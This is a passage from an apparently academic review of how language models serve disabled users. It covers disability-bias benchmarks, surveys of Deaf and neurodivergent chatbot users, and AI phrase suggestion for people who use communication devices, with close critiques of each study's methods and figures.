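A few tools already aim to help non-autistic people. *NeuroBridge* lets neurotypical people practise interpreting direct or literal messages, and its developers tested it with 12 neurotypical participants. A test that small can show whether people find the exercise useful, but not whether their autistic colleagues notice a difference.

Park and colleagues didn't test whether adding the double empathy view to a chatbot would improve its advice. Their simulation always placed one autistic character among three non-autistic ones, which made the autistic character the exception. All-autistic groups would have been a useful comparison. If the model still portrayed everyone in them as struggling, that would be stronger evidence of a deficit view. Even then, the simulation would show how the model represents autism, not how autistic people behave.

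### AccessEval and its disability-aware prompt

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested how mentioning a disability affects the answers of 21 models, across nine categories of disability. The study paired 234 ordinary questions with 2,106 versions that mention a disability. For example, one version of "How do I plan for an emergency fund?" adds "as a person with Speech Impairments". A separate language model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored the answers out of 10 for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity.

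Mentioning a speech impairment lowered the score by at least 5% in 47.6% of pairs, the highest share for any category, compared with 42.2% for hearing impairments and 37.0% for vision impairments. Some answers contained obvious mistakes, such as recommending a screen reader to someone with a hearing impairment.

These percentages count only the pairs in which the score fell. Answers vary from one question to the next, so some scores would fall and others rise even if the models treated everyone equally. The significant fall in average scores is better evidence of a real difference. But the question about speech impairments is harder, since a complete answer has to cover both emergency funds and anything specific to the disability. A lower score could reflect that difficulty as well as prejudice. The user gets a worse answer in either case, but the two causes need different remedies.

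The benchmark's criteria for a good answer are sometimes doubtful. In an analysis of common phrases, Panda and colleagues mark text-to-speech software as a poor suggestion for speech impairments, even though many people who use communication devices rely on it and the researchers' own list of suitable technologies includes it.

That list formed the basis of a disability-aware prompt, which named useful technologies for vision, hearing and speech impairments. Panda and colleagues tried it on two models with about 8 billion parameters each, in six subject areas, which gives 12 comparisons for each kind of impairment. They report higher scores in eight of the 12 speech comparisons and seven of the 12 hearing comparisons. Their detailed results show nine and five:

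| Impairment | Score rose | No change | Score fell | Average change out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 9 | 2 | 1 | +0.18 |
| Hearing | 5 | 2 | 5 | +0.05 |
| Vision | 1 | 3 | 8 | −0.04 |

The prompt seems to help most with speech impairments, where the original scores were generally lowest. The largest gain, from 7.05 to 7.69, was in one model's answers about technology. Most changes were much smaller, and a user might not notice them.

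Listing devices in the prompt also makes the model more likely to mention them in its answer. That is useful when someone asks which communication aid to buy, but a person with a speech impairment who asks about an emergency fund may only want to know how much to save.

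## Surveys and interviews with Deaf and neurodivergent users

Unlike the disclosure experiments, surveys, interviews and forum posts show what disabled people do with chatbots and what they think of the results. Much of this research concerns Deaf signers and neurodivergent people, a group that includes people with autism, ADHD or dyslexia.

### The Gallaudet survey

Huffman, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 80 Deaf and hard-of-hearing adults in the United States for *We do use it, but not how hearing people think*. The team, led from Gallaudet University in Washington, included Deaf and hearing researchers. They recruited through social media, email lists, a Deaf non-profit organisation, a university and participants' own contacts. The survey was in ASL and English, and people could answer the open questions in writing or by uploading a video of themselves signing. ASL was the main language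 for 52 participants and English for 22.

The researchers also interviewed 11 people (nine, according to the abstract of the published version). Interviewees used ChatGPT to write three emails: a request for more time on homework, a message to a teammate who kept arriving late, and a question to a recruiter about an internship.

Of the 80 people surveyed, 68 had used "text AI", the survey's name for chatbots such as ChatGPT. About 56% of these users said it made their writing more fluent, and 59% were satisfied with its help with English. One user preferred it to a tutor: "I'm not embarrassed. I just get my English corrected."

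The table compares users' answers about writing with and without text AI. Comfort is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Without text AI | With text AI |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable writing English | 63.2% | 82.4% |
| Uncomfortable writing English | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Average comfort, 44 ASL users | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Average comfort, 18 English users | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Anxious daily or weekly when writing to hearing people | 14.7% | 5.9% |
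| Rarely or never anxious | 63.2% | 83.8% |

The overall change in comfort was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The drop among English users was so small that two of the 18 could have produced it by each answering one point lower. The English users also started close to the top of the scale, so their scores had little room to rise.

The fall in anxiety was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the percentages look odd. The printed questionnaire offered only four answers (daily, several times a week, rarely and never), so the two anxiety figures in each column should add up to 100%. Without text AI, they add up to 77.9% and are identical to the two comfort figures above them. Some people may have skipped the question, or someone may have copied the wrong numbers into the paper.

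Even if its figures were accurate, the survey couldn't show that chatbots made anyone less anxious. Participants answered the "with" and "without" questions one after the other, so the survey recorded their opinion of the tool, not a change over time. Someone who likes ChatGPT will tend to give it the better score, and someone who uses it every day has to imagine or remember writing without it. The comparison also leaves out the 12 people who had never used text AI, some of whom may have expected it not to help.

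To settle the question, researchers could ask Deaf volunteers to write real messages to hearing people, with a chatbot available for a random half of the messages, and to rate their anxiety after each one. The researchers could also ask the recipients what they understood, and check with the writers whether that was what they meant.

### What English-only prompting asks of a signer

The most common difficulty, reported by 44.1% of users, was writing an effective prompt. Another 22.1% mentioned limited support for sign language, and 10.3% found the replies hard to understand.

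A signer who thinks of a question in ASL has to translate it into written English and read the answer in English. If the answer is off the point, the signer has to work out whether the chatbot made a mistake or the English was unclear. "As a native ASL user, it takes time to generate the right prompt," one participant wrote. In *Improving Deaf Accessibility in AI*, an open letter to OpenAI, Brown, a Deaf user of British Sign Language, describes people who ask a question, get a long answer full of advanced vocabulary, and give up.

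Some signers write in ASL gloss, which uses English words as labels for signs and keeps ASL word order. Participants told Huffman and colleagues that other signers understand gloss easily but hearing people struggle with it, and they suggested training chatbots on it. This training would probably help, but gloss usually leaves out facial expressions, which carry part of ASL's grammar. In a made-up example, "MEETING CANCEL WHY" could ask why the meeting was cancelled or introduce the reason, depending on the signer's eyebrows.

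A person who asks a model for better English may also not be able to tell whether the new version still means the same thing. One participant had ChatGPT improve the English of a question, then gave the result to Gemini and asked "true or false?" This may catch a factual error, but it can't show whether the new version says what the participant originally meant.

A chatbot could be designed so that people need less English to use it. Chen, Huffman and colleagues (2024), in *Real Learner Data Matters*, used a language model to write quiz questions for Deaf and hard-of-hearing students. On the advice of professors who teach such students, they chose short sentences and true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that students had less to type. When a signer's message is unclear, a chatbot could likewise offer a choice of meanings.

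Signing to the chatbot would avoid written English, but general models are still poor at understanding signs. *Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (2026) tested models on videos of single ASL signs. Accuracy improved substantially when the prompt listed all 300 possible answers, which nobody could do in a real conversation. Even with the list, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "ABOUT" for 457 videos, apparently because that word came first alphabetically.

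*SignGPT* (2026) presents a prototype that takes a signed question and gives a signed reply. Twelve Deaf ASL users aged 20 to 30 rated its answers, but they were told to ignore flaws in the rendering as far as possible. Their ratings therefore can't show whether people would find the signing good enough to use.

### Interpreters and linguistic rights

Deaf people's views on sign language technology depend partly on whether they expect it to add to human interpreters or replace them. In *Nothing about us without us*, Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 42 people who had lived in various parts of the world (21 Deaf, 12 hard of hearing and nine hearing). Of the 33 Deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents, 21 said people should develop the technology, one said they shouldn't, and 11 chose "other", often to attach conditions. The most common worries were that hearing people would profit and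 that few deaf people would lead or contribute to the work.

One respondent praised the "independence, autonomy, and critical support" these tools provide when no interpreter is available. Another saw them as "making it easier and cheaper for hearing people without regard for deaf people". Northeastern University's *Survey finds skepticism of sign language tech among Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing community* (2026) quotes Rachel Berman-Kobylarz, a Deaf lecturer who wasn't involved in the research. Berman-Kobylarz uses automatic captions for everyday conversations but wants human interpreters for medical and legal ones.

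Atwell and colleagues also suggest that people who see deafness as a disability are more open to the technology than those who see it as a cultural identity. They report 100% support in the first group, but their percentages imply that that group had only two people. Support was 77% among those who chose cultural identity and 62% among those who chose both, which doesn't fit their suggestion well.

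The survey was available in ten written languages but no signed ones, and all its authors are hearing. Both could have affected who answered. *Automatic Sign Language Translation Perspectives* (2023), an earlier American survey, offered every question in ASL video as well as English. *Access to information in deaf and hard-of-hearing people* (Gutierrez-Sigut, Lamarche and colleagues, 2026) used three signed languages and received 395 responses from the UK and Spain. That survey wasn't about AI, but it shows that a much larger and more accessible survey is possible.

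In *Deaf in AI*, De Meulder (2025), a deaf researcher in the Netherlands, uses the term "slippery slope rights" for poor substitutes that deaf communities first reject and institutions later treat as normal. For example, deaf people objected to hospitals using interpreters over video links because of unreliable connections and concerns about trust and privacy. Healthcare providers now consider video interpreting acceptable in some situations. AI translation can worry people even when it is useful, because it could spread in the same way from train stations to clinics and courts.

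De Meulder reports anecdotal evidence that services in some European countries increasingly direct young deaf adults to speech-to-text software when their allotted interpreter hours run out. Captions work best for people who read the written language well, so this shift could do the most harm to those who most need an interpreter.

*Deaf in AI* acknowledges that interpreters have drawbacks too. It opens with a deaf acquaintance who is tired of the logistics and loss of privacy that come with using interpreters, and who hopes that AI "might finally free us from this system". Signers often change how they sign so that an interpreter can follow, and De Meulder expects them to have to make similar adjustments for software. People with strong written English can choose between an interpreter and an app, but others may have to take whatever the hospital or court provides.

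### How neurodivergent people use chatbots

Much of the evidence on neurodivergent users comes from online forums. For *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (2024), Carik, Ping and colleagues collected 55,831 posts, comments and replies written between November 2022 and January 2024 in 61 Reddit communities. They analysed 1,653 of these by hand, from communities for autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety. They paraphrased the posts to protect the writers' privacy.

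Using chatbots to communicate with other people came up in 35% of the entries from autism communities, and using them for productivity came up in 26% of those from ADHD communities. In dyslexia communities, the most common use was learning, at 20%.

Some users felt misunderstood. One person with ADHD kept getting unrelated answers and wondered whether their wording was the cause. Another found the answers "very neurotypical" and had to prompt many times to get one that matched their thinking. An autistic user who wanted to discuss autism in negative terms got stock statements about how varied the spectrum is.

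Other users felt that chatbots understood them better than people did. One autistic person was relieved that ChatGPT didn't misunderstand direct questions. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes another: "It won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly." These reports are consistent with the complaints, since a chatbot can accept a blunt message and still fail to follow an unusual train of thought.

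Users had also developed their own workarounds:

- An autistic user rewrote a popular "life coach" prompt that told ChatGPT to keep asking questions, because being questioned made the user's mind go blank.
- A user with ADHD had ChatGPT ask for the day's tasks and put the simplest first, to build momentum.
- An autistic user built a version of ChatGPT that rewrites instructions from work and spells out any hidden meaning.
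- A dyslexic user added speech to ChatGPT. Nearly three-quarters of the difficulties reported in dyslexia communities concerned having to read and write so much.

*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) reports that some people also state their condition and preferences in a system prompt, a standing instruction for the whole conversation. This may make answers easier to use, but it has a possible drawback, since Wohn and colleagues found that disclosing autism made models more likely to advise against social events. Users could avoid naming their condition by describing only the preference ("use short steps and no idioms").

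None of the researchers who analysed the Reddit posts was neurodivergent, and they acknowledge the risk of misrepresenting people. The researcher who interviewed the 11 autistic adults for Wohn and colleagues' study is autistic and told participants so at the start. The interviewer could also ask follow-up questions, which isn't possible when analysing old forum posts.

### NeuroBridge

Most of these workarounds leave the neurodivergent person to do the adapting. *NeuroBridge*, the practice tool for neurotypical people, reverses this. The user chats with an AI character who prefers direct, literal language. Each exchange has four steps:

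1. The user writes a message on a topic they have chosen.
2. A language model turns it into three versions. One suits the character, and the other two could cause a misunderstanding.
3. The user picks a version, and the character replies. If the message was ambiguous, the character asks what the user meant.
4. The program explains how the character might interpret the message and, if necessary, suggests a better one.

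In one example, the user asks, "Is there a way to speed up a vision model on an embedded device?" The character wants to know whether the user is asking if this is possible or requesting specific methods. The better version asks directly which methods to use. Other exchanges cover figures of speech and emoji with several meanings. In the fourth type, the character says something blunt, and the user has to choose a reply that doesn't treat it as rude.

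Three autistic students advised the developers and tried the tool at three stages. They suggested that the character ask "Do you mean X or Y?" instead of guessing, because that is closer to how they deal with uncertainty themselves. Unlike the researchers in the persona experiments, the developers never mentioned autism in their prompts and instead gave the model examples of suitable messages, to avoid drawing on its stereotypes.

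Twelve neurotypical people aged 18 to 34 tested the tool in a university laboratory. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating was 5.83 for the statement that it helped them recognise differences in communication style, and 5.58 for the statement that it would influence how they communicate with autistic people. They generally preferred it to blogs and videos. Most could pick the clearer message when a similar situation came up again. Some felt defensive when the feedback sounded like instruction.

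The study had no comparison group, and nobody checked how participants later talked to autistic people. Participants had just used the researchers' tool, which may have made their ratings more generous. Most also thought the tool portrayed autism accurately. The developers treat this partly as a warning, because people may believe an AI portrayal whether or not it is accurate. A character who always prefers literal language could lead users to expect the same of every autistic person. A stronger test would pair trained and untrained people with autistic partners and ask the partners how well the conversation went.

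### Help in sounding conventional

Many users want a chatbot to make their writing more conventional. One autistic person wrote of using ChatGPT to "humanize my words" and sound "less like an AI". Carik and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who finds that ChatGPT supplies the subtle rules of professional email that neurotypical people seem to know already.

A Deaf participant in the Gallaudet survey had spent 15 years away from their hearing family because of communication problems. After returning, they began typing unfiltered thoughts into ChatGPT and asking for something "casual but sound firm". This led to "less conflict", and the participant felt closer to the family. Another participant said the help with English "makes me feel more like myself".

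Other users see the same help as masking, or hiding autistic traits to fit in. Ma and colleagues quote someone who used ChatGPT for more and more messages and eventually couldn't send an email without it: "It was not genuine and felt like the ultimate masking." Another user warned, "you're minimizing your unique voice". Frisch and colleagues cite research showing that autistic people want others to know them as they are, which is hard if software rewrites everything they send.

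Some people find the professional style of ChatGPT's writing both useful and inauthentic. One Deaf participant used ChatGPT to make emails about access problems and ableism sound more "polite" to coworkers and supervisors, but found phrases such as "I hope this email finds you well" inauthentic. Participants associated this idea of professionalism with "white hearing culture". A dyslexic student might care more about marks than style. One dyslexic Reddit user asked, "What is the point of having a voice if it is full of errors?"

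Both sides expect hearing or neurotypical readers to react badly to blunt or non-standard writing, but they disagree about whether the writer should have to prevent that reaction. A chatbot can help a disabled employee avoid an argument by polishing an email, but if every disabled employee does this, their managers never have to get used to other ways of writing. It seems unfair to ask employees to risk their jobs to educate their managers, so employees should decide for themselves whether to polish their messages. Tools like NeuroBridge could make a blunt message less risky to send by changing how the manager reads it.

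It is hard to tell how common each view is. In the autism communities that Carik and colleagues studied, about 14% of entries were about using a chatbot to get the tone right, and about 3% complained that its writing lacked a personal voice. These are percentages of entries, not people, and someone who benefits from sounding conventional may also have doubts that they never post.

Satisfaction ratings can miss a loss of voice. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) studied people writing essays. Those who relied heavily on a language model felt the result was much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who wrote without one. Researchers therefore need to ask about voice and satisfaction separately. They also need to ask again after months of use, since the person who described "ultimate masking" had found ChatGPT helpful at first.

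Designers could also separate kinds of help that chatbots often combine. A user might want grammar corrections without added pleasantries, or a warning that a sentence could sound angry and the option to send it anyway.

### Who is missing

The people whose writing differs most from the norm are probably the least likely to appear in these studies. A forum study can include only people who write posts, and both forum studies searched for English terms. People who can't write independently, including some autistic people who don't speak, may be missing altogether. The studies may also miss people who tried a chatbot once, got replies that didn't fit what they meant and never mentioned it online.

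Ma and colleagues analysed 3,984 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr, after using GPT-4o-mini to remove irrelevant ones. They kept only posts by people who identified themselves as autistic, which leaves out people who don't realise they are autistic or prefer not to say so in public. *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI “Power Users”* covers a narrower group, because it included only American adults with at least a bachelor's degree in computer science who used generative AI regularly.

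The Gallaudet survey reached signers better than most surveys do, but its recruitment favoured college students and people involved in the Deaf community. Only one participant was DeafBlind, although the researchers invited several. They suggest offering future surveys in ProTactile, a language based on touch. Some people had difficulty uploading a signed answer, and one asked for a video call instead, which a Deaf researcher conducted.

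## Studies of AI-suggested phrases with people who use communication devices

AAC users also have to choose between conventional wording and their own, often while someone waits for an answer. A language model can predict the next letter, write the whole remark, or do something in between. As the model writes more, the user types less but also chooses fewer of the words.

| Form of help | What the user enters | What the model adds | What the user still controls |
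|---|---|---|---|
| Next-character prediction | Every letter | Nothing, but it makes likely letters easier to select | Every word |
| Abbreviation expansion | The first letter of each word | The rest of each word | The number and order of words, and the spelling of any word |
| Extending a reply | A word or short phrase | The rest of the sentence | The main point, and which suggestion to use |
| Whole remarks | Nothing, or a few taps | Everything | Whether to say it, edit it or ask for another |

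### Predicting the next letter

Some people with severe motor impairments write one letter at a time, using software that predicts which letters are likely to come next. In Dasher, the user steers a cursor through boxes of letters, and more likely letters have larger boxes. The RSVP Keyboard flashes letters in quick succession and monitors the user's brain signals for a response. Good predictions help it identify the right letter in fewer rounds. Users of either system can write anything, but unusual words take more effort than common ones.

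Most large language models predict chunks of text called tokens, not letters, and the chunks can change as a word grows. A model might split "yeste" into "y" and "este", but "yester" into "yes" and "ter". Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, get letter predictions from these models in three steps:

1. Remove the unfinished word from the model's input.
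2. Have the model write the word again, and keep only the versions that match the letters already typed.
3. Add up the probabilities of those versions according to their next letter, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.

They also fine-tuned a small model on text that resembled everyday conversation, including film subtitles and text messages. The table gives perplexity per character, where lower values mean better predictions.

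| Model | Crowdworkers' written messages | Crowdworkers' spoken-style messages | An AAC user's presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older statistical model built for AAC | 2.562 | 2.514 | 2.885 |
| OPT-350m, not adapted | 2.398 | 2.142 | 2.244 |
| OPT-350m, adapted to conversation | 2.151 | 1.999 | 2.292 |

The unadapted language model predicted the AAC user's text much better than the older model. Adapting it to conversation improved its predictions for the crowdworkers, who had only imagined what they might say, but made them slightly worse for the one AAC user. This person has ALS and had used Dasher to write talks about life experiences, in sentences two to three times as long as the crowdworkers'. Gaines and Vertanen think that the adaptation might still suit other AAC users, or the same person in conversation, and that adapting the model to an individual might work better.

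Gaines and Vertanen's experiments used fixed texts, so they don't show whether anyone would write faster. The method also took about 61 milliseconds per letter on a powerful graphics processor, which may be too slow for Dasher on an ordinary device. Gaines and Vertanen recommend letting users control when the model applies, because people sometimes want to write something to which it assigns a low probability.

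### Expanding abbreviations

SpeakFaster, a system from Google, lets the user type only the first letter of each word. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "ishpitb", for "I saw him play in the bedroom". The model uses the letters and the conversation so far to suggest five sentences.

If none of SpeakFaster's suggested phrases is right, the user can spell out part of a word, such as "bedr", and the model tries again. If a suggestion has "backyard" instead of "bedroom", the user can select "backyard" and see other words that begin with "b". If the model never guesses the sentence, the user can still type every word in full. SpeakFaster therefore gives users more control over the exact wording than systems that build a sentence around a few keywords.

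Cai and colleagues measured the saving in effort with the keystroke-saving rate:

keystroke-saving rate = 1 − (actions taken / characters in the message)

In a simulation with a user who never made mistakes, SpeakFaster's rate of motor actions saved was 0.657, compared with 0.482 for a conventional predictive keyboard. Motor actions include selecting suggestions as well as pressing keys. According to the paper's abstract, SpeakFaster saved 57% more motor actions, but these rates give a 36% larger saving. The initials alone were enough for about two-thirds of the sentences when SpeakFaster had the conversation as context, and for about half as many when it didn't.

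Nineteen people who didn't use AAC then tried SpeakFaster on a phone. They took far fewer actions than with an ordinary keyboard, but their overall speed didn't change significantly. On average they were 13% faster when copying a script and 10% slower when composing their own replies. Typing a letter on a phone takes about half a second, so skipping letters saved little time, and it took time to turn each sentence into initials and read the suggestions.

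Two men with ALS who type with their eyes gained much more. The table gives their speed in words per minute.

| Test | Usual keyboard | SpeakFaster | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man, scripted | 4.05 | 6.54 | +61% |
| First man, own replies | 4.37 | 6.38 | +46% |
| Second man, own replies | 8.1 | 10.4 | +29% |

For the first man, each keypress took about 3.5 to 5 seconds. Finding the right sentence among the suggestions took him 13 to 21 seconds on average, but that sentence could replace many keypresses. At these speeds, a twelve-word reply of his own would take a little under two minutes instead of nearly three.

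The gain for scripted sentences is the best supported of the three. The first man's gain on his own replies wasn't statistically significant. The second man's ordinary speed was measured over six months of conversation with relatives and caregivers, while his SpeakFaster speed was measured on 27 phrases typed to a researcher. This difference in setting could explain some of his gain. Both men's keystroke-saving rates with SpeakFaster, 0.32 to 0.36, were well below the simulation's because real users make typing errors and sometimes miss the right suggestion.

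SpeakFaster was also worse at suggesting replacement words when the first man chose what to say. When he asked for a replacement, it offered the word he wanted 58% of the time in scripted conversations and 21% of the time in unscripted ones. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the difference between his vocabulary and the training data, and suggest personalising the model. The problem could be worse in daily life, because participants in the unscripted test were told to leave out personal information. A generic model is likely to miss the names of friends, carers and places.

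### Turning a few words into a sentence

In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 AAC users try live suggestions from a language model in three scenarios. The examples here are invented:

- **Extending a short reply.** The user types "tired", and the model suggests "I'm pretty tired, so I might head home soon."
- **Answering a biographical question.** Someone asks where the user grew up, and the model writes an answer based on background information that the user has supplied.
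- **Asking for help.** The user types "window", and the model suggests "Could you open the window, please?"

The user has a different kind of control in each scenario. In the biographical one, the user supplies the facts and the model words them. When the model extends "tired", it also invents a plan to go home, and the user has to notice this addition and decide whether it is true.

The AAC users who took part thought the suggestions could save time and physical and mental effort, but they wanted phrases that reflected their own style and preferences. Their opinions do not establish how much time the suggestions would save in practice.

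Speak Ease, a phone app built on GPT-4o, lets users choose a mood and a conversation partner. Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Your voice is your voice*, describe a user called John who wants to say "I want to eat pizza". If he selects "happy" and "mom", the app might suggest "Mom, I'm so happy to eat pizza tonight!" If he selects "sad" and "friend", it might suggest "I feel down today, maybe pizza will help."

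These settings could save John from typing an explanation of his mood. But the app states the mood in the message, and someone can be sad without wanting to tell a friend. In the sad version, it is also no longer clear that John wants pizza. The instructions prohibited GPT-4o from leaving out any of the user's words, but not from adding to them.

Four speech-language pathologists tested Speak Ease, but no AAC users did. One liked being able to choose an emotion, but thought only a very capable user could plan ahead and pick the right settings. The pathologists thought the feature might work better for messages prepared in advance, such as a note to a doctor, than for live conversation. Another pathologist pointed out that typing is sometimes faster than reading suggestions. These tests can reveal likely difficulties, but only AAC users can judge whether the sentences sound like them.

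### Using one person's own writing

Personal writing could supply the facts and phrases that a generic model lacks. In *Empowering AAC Users*, Pal, Das and colleagues (2024) built a system around a book by a man with spastic quadriplegia who had used AAC for decades. They used Google's Gemini model to turn passages from the book into imagined conversations, which a team with experience of AAC revised. They then fine-tuned a model called FLAN-T5 on the resulting 511 dialogues.

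They also tried retrieval, which is finding a relevant passage and giving it to a model along with the question. When someone asks the man a question, FLAN-T5 drafts a reply, the system finds the closest passage in a summary of his writing, and GPT-3.5 revises the draft to agree with that passage. Each score below is the average of six automatic measures of how closely the replies match those in the prepared dialogues.

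| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 without fine-tuning | 16.15 |
| FLAN-T5 fine-tuned on the dialogues | 21.69 |
| Fine-tuned FLAN-T5, with retrieval and GPT-3.5 | 25.26 |
| Retrieval with Llama 2 | 20.48 |

Fine-tuning brought the replies closer to the prepared dialogues. The effect of retrieval is less clear because the best system also used a more capable model, GPT-3.5, which the researchers didn't test without the retrieved passages. Retrieval with Llama 2 scored lower than fine-tuned FLAN-T5 alone.

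A high score also doesn't mean that a reply sounds like the man, because the prepared dialogues weren't his own conversations. In one dialogue, the team changed Gemini's sentence "I want you to know that my mind works well" to "My cognitive abilities are fully intact, you know." A model that produced the second sentence would score well even if the man would never put it that way. The researchers had people who knew him check the dialogues, but recordings of his real conversations would be a better standard.

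The man himself rated 30 replies from the best system. On average, he gave them 3.56 out of 5 for being realistic but only 3.0 for being representative of him, the lowest of his five ratings. He didn't rate replies from the generic model, so there is no evidence that he would have preferred the personalised ones.

### Letting the model make the joke

Humour is a good test of how much control people will give up for speed, because jokes depend on timing. In *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven AAC users. When telling a joke, four prioritised expressing themselves over timing, and three prioritised timing.

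The researchers then built four interfaces that listen to a conversation and suggest jokes:

- **Context Bubble Selection** lets the user choose which parts of the conversation to joke about, and add keywords.
- **Keywords** offers words from the conversation for the user to choose from.
- **Wizard** asks the user to pick keywords and then ideas associated with them.
- **Full-auto** suggests a joke without any input.

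Users could edit the suggestions in every interface except Wizard, which read a joke aloud as soon as they selected it. But Wizard gave them a lot of influence over what the model wrote, while Full-auto gave them little.

Five of the people interviewed tried the interfaces in role-played conversations with a researcher. Context Bubble Selection got the best ratings for matching what they wanted to say, but the worst for helpfulness. Scrolling through the conversation was hard for the two people who used a joystick or eye gaze.

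Full-auto did surprisingly well. Three of the four people who tried it rated it as effective, and the fourth was neutral. Weinberg and colleagues conclude that AAC users will trade control for speed when timing is critical. What the four participants did with the suggestions gives weaker support for this:

| Participant | Use of Full-auto |
|---|---|
| P2 | Asked for a new suggestion at least 24 times, used three after editing them, and otherwise typed original jokes |
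| P3 | Twice used the first suggestion without changing it |
| P4 | Looked through several suggestions and edited slightly before use |
| P5 | Typed every comment, apparently because the eye-gaze keyboard covered the suggestions |

Only P3 left the wording entirely to the AI. A researcher was operating the screen for P3, which made every extra step slower and may have made Full-auto more attractive. P2 seems to have used the suggestions more as a source of ideas.

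P3's experience also shows how a suggestion can affect what someone says. When asked for an opinion on pineapple pizza, P3 chose the model's reply that it was "like a funky dance party in your mouth". When asked later how well the suggestions had matched what P3 wanted to say, P3 answered, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it." This influence may be acceptable if it lets someone make a joke in time, but it would matter more if the question were about medical treatment or where to live.

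### Who is the author?

*AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship* (Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues, 2025) compares some uses of language models in AAC with facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper holds a disabled person's hand over a keyboard, supposedly to help the person type. Blinded tests have overwhelmingly found that the words come from the helper.

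Griffiths and colleagues worry that a language model could take the helper's place. To illustrate this, they had ChatGPT answer remarks about rain and a pub crawl as if it were an AAC user. The replies were friendly and made sense, but they contained nothing about the user's own opinions. When they told ChatGPT that the user lived in Mansfield and liked Marvel Comics and Manchester City, it produced more personal-sounding small talk about these subjects. But in real life a carer might have entered the details, and might have got them wrong.

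The comparison is most convincing when the user can't read the suggestions or can't easily reject them. It fits SpeakFaster poorly, because the user has a sentence in mind, enters the first letter of each word and can spell out any word in full. Griffiths and colleagues accept that language models could benefit AAC users, and they distinguish someone who understands and chooses a message from someone who doesn't understand what the device is saying.

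Griffiths and colleagues are especially concerned about children who are still learning language. A child may need time to work out an opinion as well as to express it. In one example, a therapist asks a child who a story is about. The child selects "me" on the device, the therapist asks who else is in the photo, and the child adds "Mom". If the device had produced a complete, adult-sounding story, the child would have missed the chance to build it. The argument is plausible given how children learn, but they didn't test it with children using such a device.

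AAC users also worry that listeners will doubt words that really are theirs. Zisk and Niemeijer (2025), in *Let's Look Before We Leap*, distinguish this from the problem of models getting a message wrong. Zisk uses AAC and leads research at AssistiveWare, an AAC developer that Niemeijer founded. They point out that people already assume AAC users aren't the source of their own communication, so even someone who types every letter could face more suspicion because AI suggestions exist. *Why So Serious?* also cites research in which AAC users feared that relying on AI-generated text would make them seem unable to communicate or unwilling to make the effort.

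Zisk and Niemeijer share the concern about people who are still learning to read and write, because checking a model's sentence requires the skills that the model lets them skip. But they argue that independent, expert users have the right to weigh speed against style for themselves. They expect the main beneficiaries to be fully literate people with significant motor disabilities, who can check a sentence more easily than they can type it. The SpeakFaster results fit this prediction, since the eye-gaze users gained much more than the people typing on phones.

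Lingraphica, a company that makes communication devices, describes an app called Conversations that writes replies and lets the user steer them with keywords or ask for another. The 13 people in the app's initial tests had communication impairments, but Lingraphica selected them for strong comprehension and reading. Those skills would help them spot a bad suggestion, so the tests can't show how safe the app is for people who find reading difficult.

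A personalised model could make fewer mistakes about what the user wants to say, but it needs more of the user's data. Zisk and Niemeijer warn that anything in that data can reappear in a suggestion at the wrong moment. For example, a joke meant for a close friend could appear on screen during a meeting.

Moulam (2026), an AAC user, warns in *Techno-ethics, AI and AAC* that if a developer replaces a language model designed for AAC with a mainstream one, users may have to spell out more words because the new model doesn't predict what disabled people want to say. Moulam wants developers to record such changes and make sure users understand what they are agreeing to when they turn on AI features.

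Moulam also objects to AI voices that work only online or require a subscription, asking, "What can be more harmful than being silenced?" Relying on the internet is a problem for phrase suggestions too. SpeakFaster's model ran on remote servers, and four of the seven people interviewed for *Why So Serious?* strongly preferred software that works offline.

The pathologists who tested Speak Ease were most worried about serious conversations, such as reporting abuse, where a court might ask whether the AI had led the user. One suggested filtering out certain content. Stopping the model from suggesting accusations would make sense, but the user must still be able to type any word, or the filter could prevent someone from reporting abuse. The device could also keep a record of what the user typed and what the model added, provided that the user controls who sees it.

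### What keystrokes saved can't measure

The keystroke-saving rate works well when researchers know the exact sentence in advance. In the SpeakFaster simulation, the system got credit only for reaching that sentence, so a higher rate meant less work for the same words. In real conversation, the user can also save keystrokes by settling for different words.

Suppose a woman wants to turn down an invitation with "Nah, I'm knackered." Typing its 19 characters takes 19 actions, which gives a keystroke-saving rate of zero. Her device suggests "No thank you, I'm too tired this evening." Accepting those 41 characters takes one action and gives a rate of 0.98. That score is nearly perfect, though the message is more formal than she wanted. A longer suggestion would score higher. If many users accept such suggestions, the result is the averaging effect that Teleki and colleagues describe.

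Xu and colleagues report that KWickChat, a system that writes sentences from keywords, reduced keystrokes by about 71%. This is slightly more than SpeakFaster saved in simulation, but KWickChat gives the user less control over the wording. The tests were different, so the figures can't be used to compare the systems' efficiency. They also don't measure how much the messages sound like the user.

Speed still matters, and researchers should continue to measure it. But they need other tests to find out whether the words belong to the user:

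| Question | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Does the message say what the user meant? | Have the user write down the intended message before seeing any suggestions, then compare it with the one they send |
| Does it sound like the user? | Mix assisted messages with ones the user wrote alone, and ask close friends which sound right |
| Does personalisation help? | Have the user rate generic and personalised suggestions without knowing which is which |
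| Is the user the source of the information? | Show the user a picture that the model and the listener can't see, and check whether the message describes it |
| Do listeners believe the user? | Ask them who they think chose the words, both with and without telling them that the device uses AI |

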